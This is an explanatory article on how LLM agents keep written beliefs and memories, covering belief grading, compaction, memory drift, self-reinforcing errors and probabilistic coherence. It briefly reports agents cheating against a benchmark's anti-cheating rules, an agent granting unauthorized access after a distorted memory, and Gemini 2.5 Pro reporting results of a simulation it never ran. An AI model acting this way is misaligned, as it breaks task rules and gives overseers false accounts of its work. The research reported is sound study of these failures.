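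Short beliefs also reduced the reasoning needed to choose an action. In games where R1 did equally well with and without the history, it used 62% fewer reasoning tokens to choose an action when it had only a belief, mainly because it no longer began by reconstructing the past. Updating the belief also took reasoning, so its total fell by 24%. Gemini used about a quarter less reasoning to choose its actions but 48% more in total, judging by the reasoning summaries that Google provides.

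### Rewarding the belief itself

Reinforcement learning can train an agent to write better beliefs by rewarding it for finishing the task, as in MEM1. But a single reward at the end of a game doesn't show which of a dozen beliefs caused a failure. *ABBEL* adds belief grading, which gives each belief a reward based on its content.

The researchers train the model on each belief update separately. The model writes a second belief from the same prompt, a grader scores both versions, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely. These rewards aren't added to the agent's score for the game, because the agent could then earn more by playing slowly and writing more beliefs.

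The first test used Combination Lock, a version of Wordle with three characters and no repeats. In this game, a program can work out exactly which characters remain possible in each position. Another language model converts the agent's belief into the same form, and the belief scores 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Grading stops at the first error in each game, so that the model isn't penalized again for carrying the error forward.

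Early in training, the model's written beliefs could contradict the feedback it had received. After guessing 0, 1, 2, it was told that 0 was in the lock but not in first position, and that 1 and 2 were not in the lock. It then wrote that the first position could be 1 or 2. Near the end of training, it could combine an earlier note that 2 was not third with new feedback that 2 was not first, and conclude that 2 was second.

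After the guess 0, 1, 2 above, the grader could still give full marks to a belief that left out the fact that 0 was in the lock, as long as the belief listed 0 as possible in the second and third positions. Those lists allow 294 codes, while the evidence allows only 84. As with the key and the three drawers, separate lists for each position can't record that 0 must be in one of those two positions.

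Most tasks have no exact answer to grade against. For these, the researchers reward a belief for how well the model can reconstruct the latest observation from it. Call the old belief m, the action a, the observation o and the new belief m′. The grade is

score(m′) = log p(o | m, a, m′)

This score is the log-probability the model assigns to the observation given the old belief, the action and the new belief. Suppose a programming agent asks how to round a result and the user replies "to two decimal places". The score is high if the new belief includes that detail, because the model can then predict the reply well, and low if the belief includes only the fact that the user has explained the rounding.

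By Bayes' rule, the score also equals

log p(m′ | m, a, o) − log p(m′ | m, a) + a constant

The first term is high when the observation makes the new belief likely. The subtracted term is high when the model could have written the same belief without seeing the observation. The grade therefore favours beliefs that contain new information drawn from the observation.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, it rewards keeping whatever was in the observation, whether or not the agent needs it, so a belief that nearly quotes the user scores very well. The researchers cap the score to limit this. Second, because the model can read the old belief while it reconstructs the observation, the score doesn't reward it for carrying old facts into the new belief, and only the reward for finishing the task does.

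Grading can also make beliefs longer. Halfway through training on a programming task, graded beliefs were 24% longer than ungraded ones. *CompactionRL* (2026) similarly reports that summaries grew longer and more detailed once training rewarded them.

Where length is the problem, *ABBEL* penalizes the longest belief in each attempt:

penalty = 0.01 × (longest belief in this attempt − average longest belief in the batch)

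Both lengths are in tokens. The penalty applies to the longest belief because its length is the main factor in how much memory the agent needs. It applies only when a belief exceeds 400 tokens, since the researchers found that shortening beliefs too much badly harmed performance. MEM1 could not use the penalty in this form because its notes and reasoning are the same text, so the penalty would discourage both.

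*LAMB* (2026) argues that a belief written under a length limit must leave out either some of the evidence or some of the hypotheses, because prose has to repeat shared evidence for each hypothesis it describes.

### After the same training

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks, once with beliefs and once with the full history. In Combination Lock, the agents trained on digits and were tested on letters, with 3,360 possible codes and 16 guesses. In the programming task, the agent can ask a simulated user up to ten questions, then writes a Python function that must pass ten hidden tests. The search task comes from MEM1 and has up to 16 questions at once.

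| Task | Full history | Beliefs | Beliefs with an extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination Lock: wrong guesses (lower is better) | 9.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 (graded) |
| Programming: hidden tests passed | 51.9% | 45.5% | 47.9% (graded) |
| Search: correct answers out of 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 (length penalty) |
| Search: correct answers out of 8 | 2.69 | 2.34 | 2.13 (length penalty) |
| Search: correct answers out of 16 | 3.63 | 3.44 | 3.45 (length penalty) |

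With no extra reward, the belief-only agent did worse than the full-history agent in every row, although the difference with 16 questions is small enough to be due to chance. Training reduces the performance lost by relying on written beliefs but does not eliminate it.

Graded beliefs beat the full history only in Combination Lock. There the grader knew the exact answer, while the full-history agent was rewarded only for finding the code. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better feedback during training rather than from the beliefs. In the programming task, where the grader had only the reconstruction formula, grading closed a little over a third of the gap.

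Grading may mostly make learning faster. In an earlier version of the paper, halfway through training on the programming task, the agent with graded beliefs passed 45.6% of the tests and the agent with ungraded beliefs passed 38.4%, but by the end both passed about 46%. The revised paper reports that grading halved the number of training steps needed on that task, cutting training time on four GPUs from about 20 hours to 12.

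The tests of MEM1 did not compare it with a full-history agent trained on the same questions, but the search results include this comparison. With its full history, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 0.40 of 16 questions correctly before training and 3.63 after, while a MEM1 agent built on the same model answered 2.47. Much of MEM1's original lead over full-history agents therefore came from training.

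Beliefs still save a lot of memory. With 16 questions, the longest input and output came to about 9,600 tokens for the full-history agent, 1,040 for the belief-only agent, and 730 for the belief-only agent with the length penalty.

The penalty led the agent to leave out lists of what it still had to find. Without it, one belief answered a single question and then listed more than a dozen such items, even though the questions were already in the prompt. But one of the short beliefs that *ABBEL* gives as an example contains a mistake that the paper doesn't mention. The question was whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue, but the belief compares 888 7th Avenue with a building at 110 West 7th Street. An agent that had only this belief to rely on could easily mistake that comparison for the answer.

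### Longer tasks and less frequent summaries

*ABBEL*'s tasks last at most 20 steps, its models date from 2025 or earlier, and its agents rewrite their beliefs after every action. Current coding agents work for hundreds of steps and summarize much less often. They usually keep the full history until it nears a set length, then replace it with a summary, a process called compaction.

Cassano and Rush (2026), in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model to write such summaries. They warn that compaction can make a model forget critical information, the same loss that *ABBEL* found. The model summarizes its work when the prompt reaches 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, and training rewards the summaries that lead to successful results. Compared with an untrained summarizer that followed a prompt thousands of tokens long, the trained model made half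 as many errors due to compaction and wrote summaries a fifth as long. In one task the agent worked for 170 turns and reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. Cassano and Rush don't give a score for an agent that never has to summarize, so the size of the remaining loss is unknown.

Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Beyond Token Savings*, using three open models that fixed real bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench. None of the models had been trained to summarize for this purpose.

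| What the agent keeps | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral Small 2 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 53.0% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| A summary of everything | 42.0% | 52.7% | 28.3% |
| Full history with old tool outputs deleted | 53.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% |

Deleting old tool outputs, such as file listings and test results, did less harm than summarizing everything, even though deletion requires no judgment. Summarizing only the older steps and leaving the recent ones intact also did little harm to Devstral and GLM, which scored 55.3% and 41.3%.

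Qwen did better when it summarized less often. On a smaller set of 25 tasks, Satish and colleagues let the agent's history reach 20,000 tokens, rather than 10,000, before the agent summarized it. The average number of summaries per attempt fell from about five to about one, and the success rate rose from 50.7% to 62.7%. This suggests that *ABBEL*'s agents, which rewrite their beliefs at every step, may lose more information than agents that rarely summarize.

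Keeping the full history can hurt an agent's performance in long web searches. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on difficult research questions.

| Policy | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Delete everything at a set length | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
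| Summarize at a set length | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Summarize when a checklist allows | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

Even an agent that deleted all its work and started again did better than one that kept everything. An agent that keeps everything has to stop when its prompt is full, and old dead ends can mislead it before then. Using summaries written at a set length worked no better than keeping only the last three turns, so the summaries don't seem to have kept much that was useful from earlier in the search.

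The difference came from the checklist, which has the model check, for example, that it has just settled a sub-question and isn't in the middle of working something out. In one search, the agent had verified four facts that pointed to the "Medusa mushroom". A summary written at a set length left them out, and the agent guessed "Morel mushroom". An agent with the checklist kept all four facts and answered correctly.

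A summary can also work better alongside part of the history than in place of it. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that itemized expense reports completed 71.0% of them with its full history, 79.0% with only its last five tool calls, and 91.6% with those calls and a summary of the earlier ones. But some models recall particular facts best with the full history. *MINTEval* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recalled single facts with over 80% accuracy that way, far better than with any of the memory systems tested.

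### Newer models, and what the environment remembers

Even the strongest current models lose information when they summarize. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers interrupted a successful run partway through and had one of twelve recent models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed from that summary, with its original instructions and the environment as it had left it. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average across the twelve models, and 68.5% with summaries by the best of them, Claude Opus 5.

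Some of that loss is due to a limit on actions. The agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed, so a single detour might have made it fail even with the full history. But the failures resemble those in *ABBEL*. In failed runs where the summary left out something critical, the agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often. Where the summary distorted the goal or a constraint, the agent more often committed to a conclusion it hadn't checked.

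The loss also depends on where the information is stored. When the interruption came three-quarters of the way through instead of one-quarter, success in web searches fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, while success in coding rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A search agent's findings exist only in its history, whereas a coding agent can reread the files it has already changed. Chen and colleagues also had the coding agent resume without a summary. It succeeded in 66.7% of the runs interrupted early and 71.9% of those interrupted late, so the summaries helped only when the interruption came late. Wordle and Mastermind are more like searches, because in *ABBEL* the agent has no board to look back at.

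Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same advantage in tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation. They varied how long the context could grow before the agent summarized it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, even though GPT-5.4 had to summarize more than 15 times per run at the 160,000-token limit. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust, scoring 0.38 on reproducing papers at that limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

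Those scores measure whether the agent finished the work, not whether it followed its instructions. The agent can judge partly from its files whether the work is finished. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the agents' first summaries left out about one of these rules, although the prompt asked the agents to preserve constraints. The agents that cheated had started before their first summary, so the omission didn't cause the cheating.

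Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. *ABBEL*'s agents could not have lost the rules of their game this way, because the software put the rules into every prompt.

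## How written beliefs drift, and how errors in them persist

A summary can keep a claim and still change what it means. Suppose the customer with the faulty laptop says early on, "I might have splashed some coffee near it last week." The agent rewrites its notes after every later answer, none of which is about coffee.

| Rewrite | What the notes contain | What they have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Customer thinks coffee may have splashed near the laptop last week | – |
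| 5th | Customer reports a coffee spill last week | The hedge |
| 10th | Coffee spill last week | The source |
| 15th | Laptop has liquid damage | The difference between a spill and its possible effect |

Each line is a fair summary of the one above it, but the last states a diagnosis that nobody made. The agent has become more certain without new evidence, and its notes no longer contain any reason to check the diagnosis.

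*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) measured this kind of drift by following memories through repeated rounds of extraction and rewriting. Two kinds of error increased substantially: memories placed events at the wrong time, and they presented plans or uncertain events as things that had happened. Even one rewrite can distort a memory. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a memory system turned a casual, hedged remark into a confident statement with a date. The agent then gave someone access without authorization because it relied on the confident wording rather than the quality of the source.

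A distorted memory can be almost as harmful as a missing one. *Memory Is a Derivation* gave three models a correct memory, a distorted one, or none, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Distorted memories raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. Missing memories raised it by 93 to nearly 100 points on questions that depended on them.

Rewriting can also lose a fact without misstating it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one line, about a user's favourite skincare brand, through a summary that a model kept rewriting. By session 30, the line had moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. The summary then outgrew its word limit, and the software cut off the end, including that line. By session 50, the only remaining mention of skincare was about the user's niece.

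Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a formula for drift:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

M is the current memory, and K is the truth, which in practice is an unedited log of what the agent observed. E turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim measures how similar two such lists are. This account of drift is conceptual and was not tested in an experiment. Its example is a user who likes "mild spicy food" and ends up recorded as loving very spicy food. The formula might also miss the errors that matter most, because "the laptop has liquid damage" and "the laptop may have liquid damage" are very similar texts that call for different actions.

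### How a false belief confirms itself

Suppose the agent acts on its note and recommends a new main circuit board. The real fault is a loose charging port, but on this laptop the port is part of the board, so the repair works. The agent takes this as confirmation and records that it was right about liquid damage. But a new board would have fixed either fault, so by Bayes' rule the successful repair favours neither explanation.

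Liao and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing error. An agent that has recorded only one explanation, as in the note "API X failed", rarely tests another, so it mostly sees evidence that fits its belief. An agent with an exact belief state could also stop looking too soon, but it would not grow more certain after it stopped. BeliefMem stores rival explanations partly to prevent such errors.

### Errors that return in new notes

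The mistake can outlast the repair if the agent writes itself a general lesson, such as "a laptop that starts only sometimes has liquid damage". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two ways such a lesson can do harm. An error propagates when the agent reads the lesson and acts on it. It reproduces when the agent later studies the record of those actions and draws a new lesson with the same error. Deleting the first lesson stops the agent from acting on it, but leaves the records it influenced and any lessons the agent has already drawn from them.

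Faulty lessons reproduce when an agent writing a new lesson draws on records it made while reading a faulty one (probability q), the new lesson is also faulty (α), and the system stores it (η). The chance of all three is q × α × η. If the probabilities were 40%, 50% and 90%, for example, 18% of attempts to write a lesson would result in a stored faulty descendant. A remedy can work by reducing any of the three probabilities.

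Wang and colleagues tested agents built on three open models on text-based household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted new tasks with the memory frozen. One design stored full records of past attempts, another stored lessons drawn from them, and a third stored both. A fourth, called Anti-Persistence, stored only the records. Before a task, it either showed the agent some relevant records or had the model write guidance from them, and it deleted the guidance afterwards.

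| What the agent stores | Average success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | – |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Records | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 9.3 |

The paper's title is too strong as a general claim, since every kind of memory was better on average than none. But agents that stored both lessons and records did worse than agents that stored only records. The weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, succeeded in 20.0% of science tasks with records alone and 7.2% with both. It made only about one model call per task when it had both, so it seems to have been giving up early.

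In a more direct test, the agents wrote guidance in the same way and either deleted it or stored it. Llama completed 54.7% of household tasks when it deleted the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it, slightly less than the 29.3% it completed with no memory. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0% when it deleted the guidance and 92.7% when it stored it.

These results show that stored lessons can hurt performance, but not that errors in them spread to new lessons, because a stored lesson also affects later tasks directly. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence of spread. They marked a lesson as suspect if agents succeeded less often when they had read it. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons descended from a suspect lesson were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce both the suspect lessons and their suspect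 descendants, and Wang and colleagues say the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

### Keeping the record and checking against it

Anti-Persistence fixes part of the problem. Faulty guidance can't reach the next task as a stored lesson, so η is zero. But it can still affect what the agent does, and the agent may later learn from the record of those actions. The design didn't need more model calls on average, but the agent has to store its records, find the relevant ones, choose how many to read and reread them. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the agent succeeded on 86.0% of household tasks when it read one record, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten.

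A coding agent in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) shows that repeating some facts to an agent may not protect its other beliefs. The agent was auditing 64 files in sixteen phases, and its history went through 138 compactions. After each one, a separate program sent it the same ten facts. The agent reported all ten correctly at the end, although its own last summary contained none of them. But the program did not send the list of files in each phase, and the agent's knowledge of it decayed. The agent skipped two phases, invented others with numbers as high as 52, and searched for a specification that had never existed. The run took 21% more turns and cost 36% more than the run without the program, partly because of this confusion.

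Another remedy is to compare each new note with its source. *FACTWASH* (2026) looks for hedges that a rewrite has removed, and it rejects any note it can't match to a source. In the coffee example, it should flag the change as soon as "may have splashed" becomes "reports a spill", provided the software still has the customer's words. *BetaMem* (2026), a memory system for robots, links each summary of speech to the original words, the speaker and the time. Its accuracy fell when the researchers removed those links, and also when they removed a check on each update.

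Lam and colleagues suggest a different check, which rejects a new note if it contradicts a set of protected facts. It would miss the coffee error, since no protected fact contradicts liquid damage. They also propose correcting the memory against the unedited log at regular intervals, and offer a proof that this limits drift. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after 1,000 rewrites could reach 1,000ε, but with a correction every 20 rewrites it stays near 20ε. The proof assumes that each correction works, which is hard to ensure. Lam and colleagues expect checking to slow the agent down, and warn that a strict check could reject real changes, such as a user's new address.

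Vetting lessons has mixed results. A lesson that is sound in general can still be wrong for a particular task. On the shopping tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess every lesson before an agent stored it, which raised the agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the same vetted lessons to an agent with Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### When an agent's questions stop yielding information

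An agent's estimate can also go so far wrong that it no longer asks useful questions. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, call the growing distance between the estimate and the truth "belief deviation". They measure it by

Ψ(b) = −log b(s\*)

where b(s\*) is the probability that the agent gives to the true state. If the tiger is on the left, Ψ is 0.16 for an agent whose belief in "left" is 0.85, 0.69 at 0.5 and 1.90 at 0.15. The estimate need not be in writing, so an agent that keeps its full history can deviate too.

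Zou and colleagues assume that a model makes larger updating errors when it is already far from the truth. Once Ψ is large enough, they assume, the expected extra error compared with Bayes' rule is at least mΨ − c₀, where m and c₀ are constants that depend on the model. They then prove that above some level of Ψ, which they call the belief-trap region, the agent makes no further progress on average. An agent in this region repeats itself or asks questions whose answers don't help. The proof depends heavily on the assumption, which matched the behaviour of two Qwen2.5 models on the task they report.

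The trap also interferes with training. If an agent asks three good questions, then gets trapped and wastes the next fifteen, it fails, and reinforcement learning can penalize the good questions along with the rest. T³ addresses this by ending an attempt when the agent appears to be trapped. In a number-guessing game like Mastermind, the sign of a trap is a guess that earlier feedback has ruled out. When the agent has to identify a hidden circuit, the sign is three tests in a row that eliminate no candidates.

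The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B without and with T³, under three standard training algorithms.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a number | 91.6% → 94.0% | 61.3% → 91.4% | 96.1% → 99.7% |
| Identify a circuit | 61.7% → 77.8% | 79.3% → 81.3% | 77.7% → 81.0% |
| Estimate a user's taste in films | 42.0% → 49.0% | 51.7% → 52.3% | 59.0% → 62.0% |
| Recommend unseen films | 24.3% → 38.0% | 12.0% → 32.7% | 14.7% → 55.7% |

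Before any training, the model recommended the right film 27.7% of the time, so under all three algorithms ordinary training made it worse and training with T³ made it better. T³ can also save computation. On the circuit task with PPO, training with T³ reached the same reward with a third fewer tokens.

Part of the benefit comes from shorter runs, whether or not the agent is trapped. When Zou and colleagues ended circuit runs at random, with a 10% chance at each step, success under PPO rose from 61.7% to 69.0%, almost half the gain from T³. With a 50% chance, success fell to 13.2%, because most runs ended before the agent could learn anything. T³ therefore needs a reliable sign that the agent is trapped, which someone has to find for each type of task. For the film tasks, the main version used the user's true preferences, which are available only in training. A small model with 3 billion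 parameters gained little. T³ operates only during training, so it can't help a deployed agent that gets trapped.

Liu and colleagues apply the idea of belief deviation to agents that act on written summaries. During training, they ask the model after each summary how far the task has progressed and what information it still needs. They then measure H, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of each word of its answer. The reward for a summary is

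R = 0.5 × σ(−H) + r

where r, between 0 and 1, is the score for the final answer. The function σ converts −H into a number between 0 and 0.5, so a clear summary adds at most 0.25. In successful runs H tended to fall as the agent gathered evidence, while in failed runs it stayed level or rose.

With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that read 3.5 million tokens in pieces answered 75.2% of questions correctly, compared with 71.9% for the same kind of agent trained only on final answers. The reward also raised the score on the simulated shopping site from MEM1's 70.9 to 77.3. On sets of 16 questions, it raised the number of correct answers from 1.97 to 2.43, but *ABBEL* reports 2.47 for a MEM1 agent trained without this reward, so the gain may only reflect differences between training runs. Training with the reward took about 12% longer.

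The reward favours clear summaries, even if they are false. "Laptop has liquid damage" could score better than "customer thinks coffee may have splashed near the laptop". Liu and colleagues found a version of this problem when they asked the model for its final answer instead of its progress and gaps. Rewarding certainty about that answer lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 78.2% in one test, which they attribute to premature confidence. The reward for correct final answers limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

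### Different runs from the same start

A stable agent should also behave in much the same way when it does the same task twice. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, start two runs from the same history and compare them action by action. The difference d is 0 if two actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The divergence from a starting point s is

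U(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · d(aₜ, a′ₜ)]

Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the actions of the two runs at step t, γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over many pairs of runs. The agents in this study read their full history, so their runs diverged without any rewriting of notes. When an agent keeps a written belief, its runs can also diverge because they may record the same observation differently and then build on different notes.

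Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network to predict U and used low values as a reward. They then ran each agent eight times on each of eight tasks per benchmark, with the model always choosing its most probable output. Results still varied between runs, because tools and simulated users can respond differently and hardware introduces tiny rounding differences. The researchers measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the agent's progress by the mean. On a test of tool use, training reduced this ratio from 0.90 to 0.44 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.38 to 0.28 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

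On a set of customer-service tasks, the ratio for the larger model rose from 0.78 to 0.89. One task accounts for much of this rise. The agent's average progress on it fell from 0.375 to 0.125, which matches a drop from three successes in eight runs to one. Its results varied less in absolute terms only because it failed more consistently. Average progress improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, so training for consistency usually did no harm. But the reward can't distinguish reliable success from repeating the same mistake.

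Even a full record doesn't keep a model's views stable, because the text in a prompt can shift them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral, safety and political questions before and after the models debated, read or did research. The models' answers are opinions rather than beliefs about a hidden state. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2%, usually towards the view in the text.

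The arguments a model reads on a topic don't seem to explain why reading changes its position on that topic. A good argument would sometimes justify such a change, but when Geng and colleagues blacked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, the models still changed their positions about as often, with no consistent trend. Giving the models only those sentences did not reliably reproduce the effect either. The researchers suggest that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific claims, though they matched sentences to questions by similarity of meaning, which could miss relevant evidence.

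Summaries reduced some of this drift. When the models did their own web research, they collected short excerpts and notes instead of reading whole books, and their stated positions changed less. GPT-5's positions changed on 1.7% of questions after research and 13.5% after reading, and Grok 4's changed on 10.8% and 27.2%. But when Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks where each action implied a political position, their choices changed about as often after research as after reading (9.9% and 10.1% for GPT-5, and 24.7% and 23.3% for Grok 4).

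## Do written beliefs change as the evidence warrants?

A change in a model's beliefs after it reads a book is a mistake only if the book contains no good reason for the change. Researchers judge such changes by two standards. Coherence requires the probabilities an agent states at any one time to obey the laws of probability. Correct updating requires those probabilities to change according to Bayes' rule when the agent receives new evidence.

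An agent can do well by one standard and badly by the other. In the Tiger problem, suppose an agent has heard two sounds on the left and still gives each side a probability of 0.5. Its probabilities are coherent because they add up to 1, but it has ignored both sounds. Another agent gives 0.97 to the left and 0.05 to the right, which add up to slightly more than 1, but its probability for the left is almost exactly correct.

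### Dutch books

Suppose a support agent knows that exactly one of two parts has failed, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the battery having failed and 0.5 to the charging port. If it treats these probabilities as fair prices, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if the battery has failed, and $0.50 for a similar ticket on the port. Only one ticket will return $1, so the agent spends $1.10 and loses $0.10 whichever part has failed.

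A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book, and the argument goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. A Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities break a basic law of probability. BeliefMem's scores allow a Dutch book. After one sound on each side, BeliefMem gives 0.25 to the left and 0.85 to the right, which also adds up to 1.10. Its designers don't claim that the scores are probabilities, but an agent that treated them as probabilities would accept the losing bets.

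In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B. They took questions from ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, and added closely related questions of their own to make 30 scenarios, ten for each of three laws. The table shows some of the questions, shortened, with Gemini's answers from separate conversations.

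| What coherence requires | One question | Answer | A related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win? | 55% |
| A stronger claim is no likelier than a weaker one | Will Russia hold at least 70% of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold at least 75%? | 80% |
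| Wording makes no difference | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, they were incoherent in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. When they answered in a single conversation, with their earlier answers in view, Gemini was incoherent in only 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of the 30.

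The high rates exaggerate the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy as a violation, and the models' answers involved some randomness, so a model might have given two different numbers for the same question. The low rates are also fairly easy to achieve, because a model with its earlier answer of 50% in context only has to subtract that from 100.

That is still an argument for written beliefs. The researchers think the models have learned the rules but have no common record to apply them to when the conversations are separate. An agent has such a record if it reads its earlier probabilities before writing new ones, but not if its software sends a separate request for each claim, even if the software then collects the answers in one list.

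### Comparing a model's updates with the right ones

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update correctly. In two games, five models investigated a question step by step, and after each step the researchers compared the model's belief with the result of an exact calculation.

In Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal. It lists candidates, asks a yes-or-no question, and then estimates how well each candidate fits all the answers so far. Software rescales the estimates to add up to 1. There is no standard figure for the probability that a flamingo swims, for example, so the researchers had the model play each animal in turn and recorded how likely it was to answer yes to each question.

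Suppose that only an otter and a flamingo remain, that they are equally likely, and that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes. If the model would answer yes with a probability of 0.98 for an otter and 0.40 for a flamingo, it should now give the otter a probability of 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.40), or 0.71. Ruling out the flamingo would be inconsistent with those probabilities, whether or not flamingos really swim. The game therefore tests whether a model is consistent with its own assumptions, and a model with badly wrong assumptions about animals could still get a perfect score.

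ProteinWorld has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. Each of its five worlds has eight invented classes of protein with made-up names, so the model can't have read about them. A protein has eight hidden attributes whose typical values depend on its class. The model can run six experiments to find out the protein's class. The prompt contains the starting probabilities, the distributions of all the attributes, a description of each experiment and every result so far.

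The researchers measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is another name for the relative entropy in Boyen and Koller's theorem:

KL = Σ p(c) · log( p(c) / q(c) )

Here p(c) is the correct probability of class c, q(c) is the model's, and the sum runs over all the classes. The divergence is zero if the two beliefs are identical, and very large if the model gives almost no probability to a class that the evidence still supports. Filbry and colleagues chose this measure because they think discarding a hypothesis too early does more harm in science than keeping one too long. A probability of zero would make the divergence infinite, so they replaced zeros with one in a million.

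In a small example, a protein is equally likely to belong to any of four classes before an experiment measures its "helix-torsion index" as −1.47. For each class, the table gives the typical index, its standard deviation, and the probability from Gemma 4 31B.

| Class | Typical index | Gemma without reasoning | Gemma with reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.78 ± 0.66 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
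| Thalassogen | 1.23 ± 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Nebulase | 0.94 ± 0.90 | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Cryovitin | −0.12 ± 0.13 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A reading of −1.47 is about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma picked the right class and correctly ruled out two others, but it gave Nebulase more than ten times the correct probability. The divergence was about 0.32. With reasoning, Gemma calculated each likelihood in writing and got the answer right to three decimal places.

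Across all runs, models without reasoning updated badly in both games. After only a few steps, their beliefs were far from the correct ones. This hurt their performance, because an agent with a distorted belief also chooses less useful questions. By the end, every model gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an agent that updated exactly and chose its own questions. In Twenty Questions, some of the weaker models gave the true answer a probability close to zero.

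These models had to state their probabilities without reasoning first. Three of the five also have a reasoning mode, and they did much better with it on. In ProteinWorld, their divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the exact agent. In Twenty Questions, all three improved, and Gemma stayed mostly consistent with its own assumptions for up to ten questions.

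The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors and answers cut short when the model ran out of tokens. Even after reaching the correct answer, the models tended to keep rechecking it for thousands of tokens. An agent that did this after every action to update its belief would use a lot of compute.

### Invented simulations and real ones

These protein worlds were simple enough for a formula to give the answer. In a harder version, the attributes influence one another and the experiments are noisy, so no formula exists. The usual approach is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program generates many random proteins of each class and calculates how well they fit the results.

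Filbry and colleagues gave these worlds to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It correctly set up the problem, ruled out using a formula, and named Monte Carlo simulation as the solution. It couldn't run one, but described the procedure and reported results anyway. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the typical values of the attributes. When they let it run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per class. The table shows its answers in one small example. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

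| Class | Correct | Invented simulation | Told not to simulate | Real simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

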